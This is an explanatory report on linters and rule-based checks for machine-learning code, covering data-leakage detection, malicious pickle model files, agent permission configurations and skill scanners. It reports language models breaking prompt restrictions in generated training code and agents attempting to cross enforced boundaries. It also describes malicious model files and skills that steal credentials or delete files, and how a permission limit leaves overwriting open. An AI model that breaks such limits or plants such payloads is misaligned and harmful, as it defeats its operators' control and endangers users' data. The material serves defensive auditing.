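Developers measure a model's accuracy on test data kept out of training, because a model can do well on examples it has seen without having learned anything general. Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches training anyway. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a program of about 20 lines that generates 200 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as features and a random label. The program keeps the 25 features most strongly related to the labels, then splits the examples into a training set and a test set, trains a classifier and scores it. Since the labels are random, the accuracy should be about 50 per cent, but the program reports 76 per cent, or 38 of the 50 test examples.

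The program chooses features before it splits the data, which is the wrong order. With 200 examples, the correlation between a random feature and the labels typically differs from zero by about 1/√200, or 0.07. Among 10,000 features, the 25 strongest correlations all differ from zero by more than about 0.21 through chance alone. Because the program picked those features using all 200 examples, the chance correlations are also present in the test examples and raise the classifier's test score. If the program split the data first and chose features from the training set alone, these correlations would not carry over to the test set.

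Warnings about the same mistake are standard in statistics courses. Cross-validation estimates a model's error by training and testing on different parts of the data in turn. Stanford University's course notes, *K-fold cross-validation*, refer students to *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) for the wrong way to do this. In the notes' example, someone wants to predict which of 200 people have cancer from 1,000 gene measurements. They select the 20 most significant genes using everybody's data, and only then estimate the error by cross-validation, so the data in every test portion has already influenced the choice of genes.

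Random data with 50 times as many features as examples is an extreme case. When Yang and colleagues removed leaks from real notebooks, the accuracy often changed little or not at all. But they also heard of research teams at large technology companies that had accidentally evaluated models on their own training data, with entirely misleading results. A rule against leakage flags both kinds of case but can't distinguish them from the code alone.

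### Finding the leak in code

This short program leaks through a scaler, which subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

```python
X, y = load_data()
X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)     # uses every row
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
print(model.score(X_test, y_test))
```

If a script scales the data before splitting it, the scaler computes the mean and standard deviation from all the rows, including those that later become test data. A simple rule can find this by parsing the file into a tree of statements and calls, and warning if a call to `fit_transform` comes before a call to `train_test_split`.

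*Beyond Local Patterns* (Mahmoudi, Moha et al., 2026) gives an example that such a rule misses. One file defines a function that scales its input, another defines a function that splits data, and the main program imports both and calls them in the wrong order, scaling before splitting. No single file contains both calls the rule looks for, so the rule finds nothing. The rule can also raise a false alarm when a scaling function is defined at the top of a file but called only later, on training rows, because `fit_transform` still appears before the split in the file.

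A data-flow analysis follows the data instead of the order of the lines. Yang and colleagues went through the documentation of five common Python libraries and labelled functions by how they treat rows. A function that replaces missing values with a given number handles each row separately, so it can't carry information from one row to another. A function that computes a column's mean combines rows, so it can. Some functions also create new rows from old ones. The tool works out which variables derive from which, finds the places where the program trains or scores a model, and reports three kinds of leakage:

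- *Preprocessing leakage*: the training data depends on a calculation that combined rows from the test data, as with the scaler.
- *Overlap leakage*: the training and test data appear to share rows.
- *Multi-test leakage*: the program scores models repeatedly on the same data and has no unused test data left. Picking the best of several models by their test scores is a way of fitting to the test data.

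In the short program, the tool can trace a path from all the rows, through the scaler, to `X_train`, and another from the same rows to `X_test`. It would find the same paths if the scaling happened in a function elsewhere in the file.

The analysis has to guess whether two datasets share rows. If a program makes two datasets out of one, the tool normally assumes that it split them properly, and so it misses the fault in this line:

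```python
train, test = rows[:100], rows[50:]
```

Fifty rows end up in both sets. Yang and colleagues knowingly accepted this kind of case because they consider such mistakes very rare, and catching them would mean either more false alarms or running the program. The check also can't trace data that a program saves to a file and loads again.

### How much leakage the analysis finds

Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 100 public notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output. Six contained syntax errors that stopped the analysis. In the other 94, the tool gave 41 warnings, of which 40 were correct, and missed 19 leaks, for a precision of 97.6 per cent and a recall of 67.8 per cent. Six of the misses involved libraries whose functions nobody had labelled, and three came from models that the notebook stored or loaded externally. The researchers also report an accuracy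 of 92.9 per cent, but this figure counts every notebook three times, once for each kind of leakage. Most of those 282 cases are clean, so a tool that never gave a warning would still score 79 per cent.

The recall may be somewhat too high, because a leak does not count as a miss if both the tool and the author who labelled the notebooks overlooked it. This author read the notebooks and labelled the leaks, then consulted a second author only where the labels and the tool disagreed. They corrected the labels of seven notebooks this way, so even an expert looking for leaks makes mistakes.

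The researchers then ran the tool on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub and got at least one warning for 29.6 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, since 40 of the 100 notebooks they checked by hand had a leak. The tool flagged a smaller share of tutorials than of homework assignments, but still 16.2 per cent. In preprocessing leaks, the faulty step was on average 293 lines away from where the model was trained, which helps explain why people overlook them. Some libraries offer a pipeline object that fits the preprocessing on training data only. Just 5.5 per cent of the notebooks used one, and 18.1 per cent of those still leaked, often because the pipeline covered only part of the preprocessing.

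*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the analysis into an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that highlights each leak and offers a correction. For overlap leakage, it replaces the full dataset with the training set in the call that trains the model. For preprocessing leakage, it moves the split above the preprocessing. For multi-test leakage, it inserts a call that loads new test data, but the developer still has to find the data. Truong and colleagues tried the extension on 31 files and had three students use it, but they did not measure its accuracy and rely on Yang and colleagues' figures. The preprocessing correction they print as an example would make the program stop with an error, because the line it moves up splits a variable, `X`, that no earlier line defines any more.

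Some leakage leaves no trace in the code. A developer might run the same notebook cell thirty times with different settings and keep the version with the best test score. The finished notebook contains only one evaluation, so analyzing it cannot reveal the other 29. For work done under contract, Yang and colleagues recommend giving the test data to a separate evaluator so that the developers never have it.

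Test questions can leak into a language model's training when the huge collection of text a company gathers contains them. Anyone with access to the text can search it for the questions, but outsiders usually have no access. *Membership inference* is an attempt to infer from a model's responses whether it was trained on a given example. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) applies this to benchmarks of programming problems. Averaged over eight test settings, the method's precision was 0.67 and its recall 0.65. About a third of its positive findings were wrong, compared with one in 41 for the analysis of notebooks. The tasks differ, but the comparison gives some idea of how much an auditor loses without the code and data.

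### General linters on machine-learning code

In *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects*, van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2021) ran Pylint, a widely used Python linter, on 74 machine-learning projects from research papers and data-science competitions. Pylint issued at least one "error" message, its category for probable bugs, for every project, with a median of 56 per project.

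Many of these errors were false alarms. The most common one, with 5,860 instances, means that a program uses something that a library does not contain. Van Oort and colleagues inspected several of the projects with many such messages and found that most came from correct uses of PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training neural networks. Pylint flagged basic functions such as `torch.tensor` and `torch.max`. Much of PyTorch runs on C code for speed, and Pylint has trouble extracting names and types from such libraries. Pylint's developers suggested switching the rule off, at least in part, but Pylint would then miss real mistakes in the affected calls.

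Some of Pylint's other rules fit the field poorly. It flagged 19,905 names, some for being too short, though short names may be clearer to readers who know the underlying mathematics. Most of the 19,921 indentation problems it reported came from projects by DeepMind, which indents by two spaces instead of four. The tests used Pylint 2.6, and later versions may handle PyTorch better. Still, the results show that a rule can work well for ordinary Python but be unreliable for machine-learning libraries.

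### Rules written for machine learning

In 2022, Zhang, Cruz and van Deursen published a catalogue of 22 "code smells" in machine-learning programs, patterns that suggest a problem without proving one. The catalogue includes data leakage, leaving the random seed unset, relying on a library's default settings for a model, and failing to clear the gradients (the computed directions of improvement) between training steps. Several tools now include lint rules based on the catalogue.

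*Automatic Identification of Machine Learning-Specific Code Smells* (Hamfelt, Rocha and Britto, 2025) presents mlpylint, a tool that covers 20 of the 22. Fourteen of its rules look for a clear pattern. The other six, including the rule for leakage, only offer advice because their patterns are too general to confirm a problem. The tool checked 160 projects, with about 10 million lines of Python, in 36 minutes and produced 5,380 warnings. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, all 351 warnings from the clear rules were correct, as were 254 of the 345 pieces of advice. Among the advice rules, the leakage rule was correct 138 times out of 144, while a rule about failing to free memory was correct 65 times out of 143.

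A perfect score of this kind shows that the pattern is present, but not that it does harm. Most of the 351 warnings concerned random seeds, and Hamfelt and colleagues observe that programmers sometimes set a seed for one library and not for another. This may be an oversight or a deliberate choice, and they leave that judgment to the developer. They also did not measure recall. When Mahmoudi and colleagues later did so on different code, mlpylint found 6.38 per cent of the cases. High precision makes a tool pleasant to use, but with recall this low, a clean report is very little evidence that the code is free of the patterns the tool checks for.

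*MLScent* (Shivashankar and Martini, 2025) reports a recall of 0.875 for a tool with 76 detectors. The test used 72 entries from the projects of seven developers, who annotated parts of their own code. The paper does not state the tool's precision, but it gives an F1 score of 0.933. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so this score requires a precision of 1, which means the test recorded no false alarms. That would be remarkable for 76 detectors, and it seems more likely that the test had no way to count false alarms. On 43 popular projects, the tool produced about 54,500 warnings, including 438 about the unexplained use of the number 10.

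### SpecDetect4ML

Mahmoudi and colleagues' tool, SpecDetect4ML, covers all 22 smells and has the most careful evaluation of the group. Each rule is a short logical statement built from a library of 87 reusable conditions. For instance, the rule on default settings flags any call to a machine-learning method that does not set its hyperparameters, which are the settings chosen by the developer rather than learned during training.

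The tool can evaluate the same rules in two modes. The simpler mode uses only the syntax tree of each file. The full mode uses a *code property graph*, which adds the order in which statements can run, the flow of values between them, and the links between functions and files. Since the rules stay the same, any difference in the results comes from this extra information. With the full mode, recall rose from 68.62 to 88.14 per cent and precision barely changed, from 90.43 to 90.32 per cent, but the analysis took about three times as long.

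Mahmoudi and colleagues also tested earlier analysers, each on the rules it supports. CodeSmile, which analyses syntax and covers 12 smells, had a precision of 90.96 per cent and a recall of 61.27 per cent. mlpylint had a precision of 92.31 per cent and a recall of 6.38 per cent. Three language models given the same rules each found fewer than half of the cases. The static tools' warnings are about equally reliable, and the tools differ mainly in how many cases they miss.

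The precision figure comes from 886 warnings that reviewers checked by hand. They sampled at least 40 for each rule where that many existed, so that rare smells would be represented. The tool's full output is far less balanced, with 54 per cent of its warnings concerning uncontrolled randomness. It gave 134,460 warnings across 890 projects, or about 150 per project. The precision a user sees therefore depends heavily on that one rule, whose own precision may be higher or lower than 90 per cent.

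### Where the recall figure comes from

Measuring recall requires a list of real cases found without the tool's help. Six people with machine-learning experience, three of them from industry, read 605 files from ten projects, which ranged from 245 to about 890,000 logical lines of code. The readers did not know the tool, its rules or its output, so they could not simply confirm what it had found. Their initial agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then compared their findings and resolved the disagreements. The final list had 2,547 cases, and SpecDetect4ML found 2,245 of them.

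The recall of 88.14 per cent is thus a share of the cases that six careful readers noticed. Cases that all six overlooked are not on the list, and a leak that runs through several files is hard for people to spot too. Nearly half of the listed cases (1,242) concern uncontrolled randomness, and only four concern data leakage. SpecDetect4ML found three of those four and raised six false alarms about leakage in the same files, so its good overall figures are weak evidence of how well it detects leakage.

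The tools also seem to define leakage differently. mlpylint gave 1,042 leakage warnings for 160 projects, while SpecDetect4ML gave 140 for 890 projects, about one-fortieth as many per project. Both rules are based on the same catalogue entry. The projects differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap, so the two rules probably detect different things. A company that reports "no data leakage found" therefore tells an auditor little unless it also names the tool and the version of the rule.

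Mahmoudi and colleagues then sorted the cases by where a reader has to look to decide whether the smell is there:

| Where the deciding evidence is | Cases | Found from syntax alone | Found with the full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one statement or call | 383 | 353 | 353 |
| In the order of statements within a file | 1,221 | 1,173 | 1,173 |
| Spread over several functions in a file | 607 | 205 | 594 |
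| Spread over several files | 94 | 17 | 81 |
| In configuration files, command-line options or the environment | 132 | 0 | 44 |
| Visible only when the program runs | 110 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler analysis does as well as the full analysis on the first two rows, so a team that wants quick feedback while editing can use it for those cases. The full analysis helps when the evidence is spread across several functions or files. For the last two rows, the source code often does not contain the answer. They account for 198 of the 302 cases the tool missed, and without these rows its recall would be about 95 per cent.

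The same smell can belong in different rows in different projects. In Mahmoudi and colleagues' example of leakage across three files, the program scales the data only if `cfg.scale` is on. An analyser can establish that the code would leak with that setting on, but an auditor also needs a run's configuration to know whether that run leaked. A linter could read the configuration too, if the company kept it. The count of 110 cases that only become visible at run time is probably too low, because people found them by reading code and would have missed any that left no sign there.

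False alarms often occur because a rule cannot account for the programmer's purpose. Most training programs should clear the gradients after each step, but some deliberately accumulate them over several steps to imitate a larger batch, and this code looks the same as code where the programmer forgot to clear them. Test files also cause false alarms because they sometimes break a rule on purpose to see what happens. Mahmoudi and colleagues therefore treat every warning as a place for a person to look, not as a defect.

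### An audit of 1,020 machine-written programs

Rules of this kind can also check whether a language model followed its instructions when it wrote training code. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* reports an audit that used detectors for six restrictions from the prompt, including a limit of three learners (component models) per program and a ban on hyperparameter search inside the program. The audit confirmed 22 of the 24 flagged programs as violations.

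Of the 22 programs with confirmed violations, 13 combined four learners, five built their own form of cross-validation, and four refitted their data preparation while making predictions. The two false alarms were permitted uses of an object that splits data. Three language models had each written 340 programs. GPT-5.4-mini wrote two of the programs with violations, DeepSeek wrote seven and Qwen3 wrote 13. Excluding the 22 programs did not change the researchers' main conclusions.

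The detectors found no program that broke the ban on hyperparameter search, but the researchers explain that the detectors could have missed some. One detector recognises a loop over a written list of values, such as `[0.1, 1, 10]`, but not a loop over `range(10)`, which can do the same job. Another detects programs that switch between types of model with an `if` statement, but would miss one that picks the model from a dictionary. The check for the limit on learners has a similar gap, because 74 of the 759 programs that combined several models did not list them in a form that the detector could count.

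A separate count in the same project gives a rough idea of how much such detectors miss. The researchers counted programs that used their own code, instead of a library function, to combine the predictions of several models. An automatic search found 75, and manual review found 14 more, so the search caught about 84 per cent of the known total. This pattern was not one of the six restrictions, and the detectors for those may be better or worse.

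The system scored candidate programs on a separate part of the training data and read the official test data only after it had chosen a winner, so the project did not depend on a lint rule to keep the test data out of the search. This resembles the arrangement that Yang and colleagues recommend for contracts, and it works even if a program contains a form of leakage that no detector recognises.

### Rules for datasets

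A linter can also check the data itself. The Data Linter, which Hynes and colleagues introduced in 2017, inspects a training dataset, flags likely problems and suggests feature transformations. Suppose a table stores postal codes as numbers. A model may treat 90210 as nine times as large as 10023, although the codes are only labels. The training code looks correct, but a rule can detect that a column of whole numbers has the form of postal codes and suggest treating it as categories.

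Shivashankar and Martini list several later tools that extend the idea. Datalab looks for wrong labels, outliers and duplicates. Great Expectations lets a team write its own conditions for the data, for instance that an age must lie between 0 and 120. Deepchecks validates both data and models. The comparison covers the tools' features, but not how often their warnings are correct.

Some leaks are easier to find in the data than in the code. Deepchecks can compare the finished training and test sets and report rows that occur in both. This would expose the overlapping slices that Yang and colleagues' analysis misses, because the comparison does not depend on how the rows got there. However, identical rows are not always a fault, since many people will have the same entries in a table that records only age group, sex and region. An exact comparison also misses altered copies, such as a cropped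 photograph.

The scaler in the short program also leaves a trace in the data. If a scaler uses only the training rows, every column of the scaled training data has a mean of zero, apart from rounding. If it uses all the rows, the mean is zero only across the training and test rows together. A rule could check for this difference. Selecting features with the help of the test data leaves no such trace, because the remaining columns keep their original values, so an auditor needs the code to find that mistake.

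Other leaks depend on what the data means, so Yang and colleagues exclude them from their analysis. A hospital dataset might contain several scans of each patient. If a program splits the scans at random, the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets, and the model may do well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. A rule can easily check that no patient is in both sets, but only after someone has specified which column identifies the patient. A column that records the treatment may also reveal the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. A program can report that the column predicts the diagnosis suspiciously well, but someone who knows how the hospital collected the data has to decide whether the column would be available at the time of the prediction.

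Some of the most useful rules for language models' training text are also the simplest. If the Apertus team had listed the files its training run should load, a rule comparing that list with the files the script actually loaded could have stopped the discarded run before it started.

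## Rules for model files, software dependencies and agent permissions

To deploy a model, a company loads a file of weights, installs third-party software, and often gives the model tools to act with. Rule-based checks can cover all of this before launch. They are most reliable at checking simple facts, such as a file's format or a missing version number, and much less reliable at distinguishing harmful files from harmless ones.

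### Model files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a part of the Python language that turns almost any Python object into a file. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the object step by step, and some of its instructions can import a function and call it. This example is harmless:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):      # how to rebuild this object
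        return (print, ("Hello from inside the file",))

saved = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
pickle.loads(saved)            # prints the message
```

Here, rebuilding the object calls `print`, so the message appears as soon as somebody loads the data. If the saved data specified a function that runs system commands, loading it would run those commands. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious pickle models that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. They were on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

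A scanner reads a model file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they import against a list. ModelScan warns about functions on a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling warns about any function that is not on a short list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods. A restricted loader loads the file but stops if an instruction would import a function outside its safe list.

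*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the three scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Kellas and colleagues had earlier tested ModelScan and two restricted loaders on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, and Qin and colleagues included this collection in theirs.

| Tool | Tested by | Harmless files flagged or refused | Malicious files passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
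| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
| PickleBall's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |

The percentages from Qin and colleagues exclude files that a scanner failed to read. This makes ModelScan look better than it was, because it couldn't read about a fifth of the collection. Its scores imply that it flagged 76 of the 92 malicious files, passed 7 as safe and couldn't read the other 9.

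PickleScan's scores imply that about three-quarters of its warnings were false, even though one in eleven of the files was malicious. Malicious files are much rarer among popular models, so an even larger share of warnings there would be false. Hugging Face's scan labelled 21 files from popular new repositories "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found all 21 harmless. Most were image-recognition models that use `getattr`, a function that fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use `getattr` too, so its presence alone doesn't show whether a file is dangerous.

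DITTO, the tool that Qin and colleagues built, therefore records how a file would use each suspicious function and uses a language model to assess the record. It flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless files and missed none of the malicious ones, but it missed 24 when run with a different language model. Both research teams also built malicious files that existing scanners failed to detect.

SafeTensors, a model file format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights and the information needed to arrange them. It has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file cannot run code stored in it. A lint rule can therefore reject model files in any other format without having to detect whether a particular file is malicious. The rule does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves, because a SafeTensors file can store any weight values.

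Restricted loaders give some of the same protection to people who still need pickle, but they also block legitimate models. PyTorch's loader blocked 95 of the 252 harmless files. Flair is a library for analysing text, and its developers turned off the loader's restrictions so that their models would load. A lint rule that flags code turning off these restrictions would be useful.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3 per cent of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second count covers only new repositories, so it suggests that developers are moving away from pickle. However, many older files remain in use.

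### Dependencies, credentials and signatures

*lintML* is a small security linter for research code, which often doesn't get the checks that companies apply to finished products. It searches Python files and notebooks for plaintext credentials (passwords and access keys), unsafe file loading, saving in unsafe formats, and the use of untrustworthy material from elsewhere. It ignores formatting, and its developer wants most runs to produce no warnings. It relies mostly on two existing tools, TruffleHog to find credentials and Semgrep to match patterns in code.

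Larger projects use several related checks:

| Check | What the program reads | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependencies | The list of packages to install | Every entry names an exact version | Whether that version is safe |
| Component inventory | A list of components and a database of known flaws | No listed component has a recorded flaw | Unlisted components and undiscovered flaws |
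| Credentials | The text of the files | Nothing looks like a key that the rules cover | Unusual keys, and keys stored elsewhere |
| Signature | A file, its signature and the signer's public key | The holder of the matching private key signed exactly this file | Whether the file is harmless |

If a project doesn't pin the versions of its dependencies, it can install different code next month even though nobody has edited the project. Unpinned dependencies are common in agent skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 2,871 that declared a dependency, 2,830 left at least one unpinned. The study also checked whether the packages existed, but a package that an attacker has registered under a name similar to a legitimate one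 would pass that check.

Signatures have the same limitation, since an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key. They are useful when the user already trusts the signer and wants to check that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks at ClawHub, one of these marketplaces, where signing was still only a proposal at the time.

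A credential rule needs some care because example code is full of fake keys. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, describe a check with three steps. It first looks for text that matches one of more than 40 patterns, such as the standard opening of a company's access keys. It then measures how varied the characters are, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text made up of character i. A string of sixteen x's has an entropy of 0, and a string of sixteen different characters has an entropy of 4. Real keys are usually random, so the check discards low-entropy matches as placeholders. Finally, it assigns lower confidence to matches from test or example files.

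Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 faults in a benchmark of agent software that the same researchers built, and gave 6 false alarms. One of the two faults it missed was a credential in a text document. Semgrep gave no false alarms but found only 10 of the 42 faults, including just one of the 12 that involved credentials. Apparent leaks also occur in public skills. Koc and colleagues had to remove 387 strings that looked like credentials before they could release a dataset of these skills.

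### Enforced limits and requested limits

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by editing files or sending messages. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count by Stein in which tools that change something outside the model rose from 27 to 65 per cent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers can put limits on an agent in a configuration file like this invented one:

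```json
{
  "tools": ["read_file", "write_file", "send_email"],
  "write_only_in": ["/reports/"],
  "network_hosts": ["mail.example.com"],
  "max_spend_usd": 5,
  "needs_approval": ["send_email"]
}
```

A linter can check every line of an agent's permissions. It can confirm that the agent has no tool for deleting files or running system commands, can write to only one folder, has a low enough spending cap, and needs a person's approval for each email. If the surrounding software enforces these limits, it blocks forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that most research on agent privileges puts enforcement outside the model in this way. For example, the Progent system applies a policy to each tool call, and AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent can see at each step.

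Developers also write limits into prompts and instruction files, which the model may or may not follow. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected security rules from 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and looked for a built-in control that could enforce each one. "Do not run rails credentials" has an exact equivalent, a permission rule that blocks the command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because the built-in controls can match commands and file paths but can't read what a commit contains. Yan found equivalents for 4.4 per cent of the rules by the strictest standard and about 16 per cent by the loosest. Teams can enforce some of the others with extra code, such as a credential scanner, but the instruction file doesn't show whether they have.

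These sources offer little evidence on how much a written rule helps by itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents at software-enforced boundaries. An agent tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without a file of written rules and 2 with one. That is too few attempts to tell whether the file made a difference.

### Reading a configuration correctly

Many agent configuration files contain no permission limits to check. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that only 31 of 6,145 such files (0.5 per cent) declared explicit permissions, compared with a third of the files that set up automated software builds.

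A linter for agent permissions has to account for exactly what each setting does. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prints a settings file meant to keep a coding agent off the web. The file allows every system command but denies web search and a few download programs by name. Other programs can also reach the network, so this list alone doesn't keep the agent offline. The file also turns on a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach. But Yan notes that Claude Code's sandbox blocks unlisted websites only under an additional strict setting, so a linter would have to check for that too.

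*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,660 public setups for coding agents and found that 409 (15.4 per cent) used an unpinned tool package or approved a broad class of commands in advance. For example, `Bash(python:*)` approves any Python program, including one that deletes files. The researchers distinguish between whether a setting is declared, how the agent software interprets it, and whether a real deployment uses it. Their scan established only the first.

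They also misinterpreted what approving the `find` command allows. Their scanner treated it as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. But Claude Code's documentation excludes that use of `find` from the approval, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. A second script, written to check the scanner, had missed the error because the same team wrote both scripts with the same assumption.

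The `allowed-tools` field in agent skills lists tools that the agent may use without asking. The agent can still use others, though this field, too, is easy to misread as a limit. Pandey and colleagues found the field filled in for 770 of 6,061 skills. Of those lists, 59 per cent omitted at least one ability that a language model had inferred from the skill's files.

Linters can also raise false alarms because the configuration is only part of the program. *λ_A* (2026) describes a linter that reached a precision of 54 per cent on 835 agent configurations, since accompanying Python code often supplied what seemed to be missing. The linter's correct findings included 88 configurations that gave the agent no way to stop.

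A linter also has to be able to parse the language the code is written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a static analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable programs that supply tools to agents. The analyser detected both Python programs but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it could not parse properly. Running the programs exposed the seven it had missed.

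### Looking for harmful skills

Some scanners go beyond permissions and try to identify dangerous skills, but their results often differ. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69 per cent of cases, and 81.9 per cent of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. The results differ partly because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware in the files, while SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive authority.

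The share of skills that a study calls risky depends heavily on how it defines risk. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one vulnerability pattern in 26.1 per cent of 31,132 skills, using a detection method with 86.7 per cent precision and 82.5 per cent recall. The patterns include poor habits such as unpinned dependencies. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) flagged only 1.75 per cent of 138,133 skills. It examined only the main instruction file of each skill and set its threshold well above the scores of most ordinary skills. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which naturally contain code that looks dangerous.

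In tests, scanners missed many skills known to be malicious. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best existing static scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks, and VirusTotal flagged none. Chen and colleagues wrote their own malicious samples, and their static checks caught 26 of the 28 that stole data but none of the 11 that destroyed files or damaged file permissions. Code that steals data often reads a credential, encodes it and sends it over the network, which is a recognisable sequence. But a line that deletes a user's projects can look like one that deletes temporary files.

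### What a permission leaves open

Suppose a company uses the invented configuration above and has a lint rule that the agent must not be able to delete files. The configuration passes because it contains neither a delete tool nor a tool for running system commands. If the software enforces the configuration and each tool does only what its name suggests, the agent cannot delete files. But it could still use `write_file` to replace last quarter's report with an empty file, and the company would lose the contents just as if the agent had deleted the report.

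The company could restrict `write_file` to creating new files, which would stop the agent from overwriting a report. A linter can check this restriction too. But the agent could still put the wrong sales figures in a new report. A permission rule limits what the model can do, but it can't check the model's choices within those limits, such as which figures it writes.

A better permission would depend on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job, and notes that the same action by the same skill can be proper for one task and excessive for another. Emailing a report is reasonable if the user asked for the email, but it is a leak if the user only wanted a summary. A linter that runs before the agent starts can't take this into account, because the user hasn't made a request yet.

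An approval step leaves such decisions to a person, and a linter can confirm that the step exists. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the commercial agents often make users choose between a burdensome number of manual approvals and letting a language model decide.

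## False alarms, missed faults and whether anyone acts

The third premise of the case for transfer is that people act on a checker's warnings. Several companies have published accounts of running static analysis on large amounts of ordinary software. Their developers often ignored the warnings, and how often depended mainly on the share of false alarms and on when the warnings appeared.

### Why a rare fault produces mostly false alarms

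Suppose a team makes 10,000 changes to its code, and 100 of them contain a particular kind of fault. A checker flags 80 per cent of the faulty changes, but also 5 per cent of the 9,900 sound ones. It gives 80 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Its precision is 80/575, or 14 per cent, so a developer who investigates a warning finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven.

In general, let π be the share of changes that are faulty, r the recall, and f the share of sound changes that the checker wrongly flags. Then:

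precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When faults are rare, lowering f raises precision much more than raising r does. If the checker caught all 100 faulty changes, its precision would rise only to 17 per cent. If it flagged 0.5 per cent of the sound changes instead of 5 per cent, it would give about 50 false warnings, and its precision would be 62 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, it could give only about nine false warnings in 9,900 sound changes.

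The proportion can also get worse over time. Reid's *False positives over time* summarises a 2005 position paper by Andy Chou, a co-founder of the software company Coverity, who observed that developers fix the real defects and tend to leave the false alarms in the code. Suppose the first checker reports on the whole codebase after every 10,000 changes, and developers fix every real defect it reports. The tenth report then contains 80 correct warnings about recent changes and 4,950 false ones from all ten rounds. Its precision is 1.6 per cent, although the checker is no worse. Many companies therefore show developers only the warnings that a new change has caused.

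### FindBugs at Google

FindBugs looks for common bug patterns in compiled Java programs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to make it part of everyday work at the company. In 2006, a small team began running it every night over Google's codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual routine and did not clearly separate new warnings from old ones.

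The team then sorted through the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. Many of the bugs were real, but a large share were not important enough to fix.

In the third attempt, FindBugs ran whenever a developer sent a change for review and showed its warnings as comments beside the code. Developers could suppress warnings and filter them by confidence, so people working on the same code could see different results. Google dropped this system when it replaced its review tool in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the warnings. By 2014, FindBugs was available only as a separate command. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that 35 developers ran it that year, 20 of them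 only once.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Google's later systems use a different definition of a false alarm. An *effective false positive* is a warning after which the developer takes no positive action. A correct warning therefore counts if the developer misunderstands it and does nothing, while an incorrect one doesn't count if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it improves the code.

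One of Google's Java checks shows how much a warning's wording can matter. It warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, but many programmers had used other placeholders and thought they had passed the right number of arguments. About once a week, somebody reported the check as faulty, although it was right every time. The reports stopped when the team changed the message to say that only `%s` works.

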